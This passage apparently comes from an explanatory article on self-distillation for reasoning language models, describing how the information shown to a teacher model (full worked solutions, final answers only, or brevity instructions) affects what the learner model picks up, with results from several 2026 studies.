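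According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, the same information harms models trained to reason at length but helps models trained only to follow instructions. This may be because the latter rarely check their work, so they have little of that habit to lose and can still learn from the direction of the teacher's solution.

What the teacher sees also matters. An instruction to be brief is the same for every problem, so the learner can adopt the resulting behaviour without guessing anything. LMSYS (2026) reports a self-distillation experiment in which a Qwen3.5 model learned the teacher's shorter reasoning and kept its performance, with no reward for correct answers. Behaviour that depends on seeing the solution to one problem is harder to pass on, because the learner won't have the solution to the next.

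Designers can therefore try giving the teacher less information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes ATESD, a method that learns how much of a worked solution to show the teacher. This resembles the mask over the hole in the peg experiment, except that ATESD always gives the teacher the final answer.

A model can still get worse when its teacher sees only the final answer and not the worked solution. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares teachers that see a full solution, only the final answer, or a solved problem unrelated to the one at hand. It also varies the answers, for example by writing the same value as a different fraction. One of the models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every answer-only test, however the answer was written.
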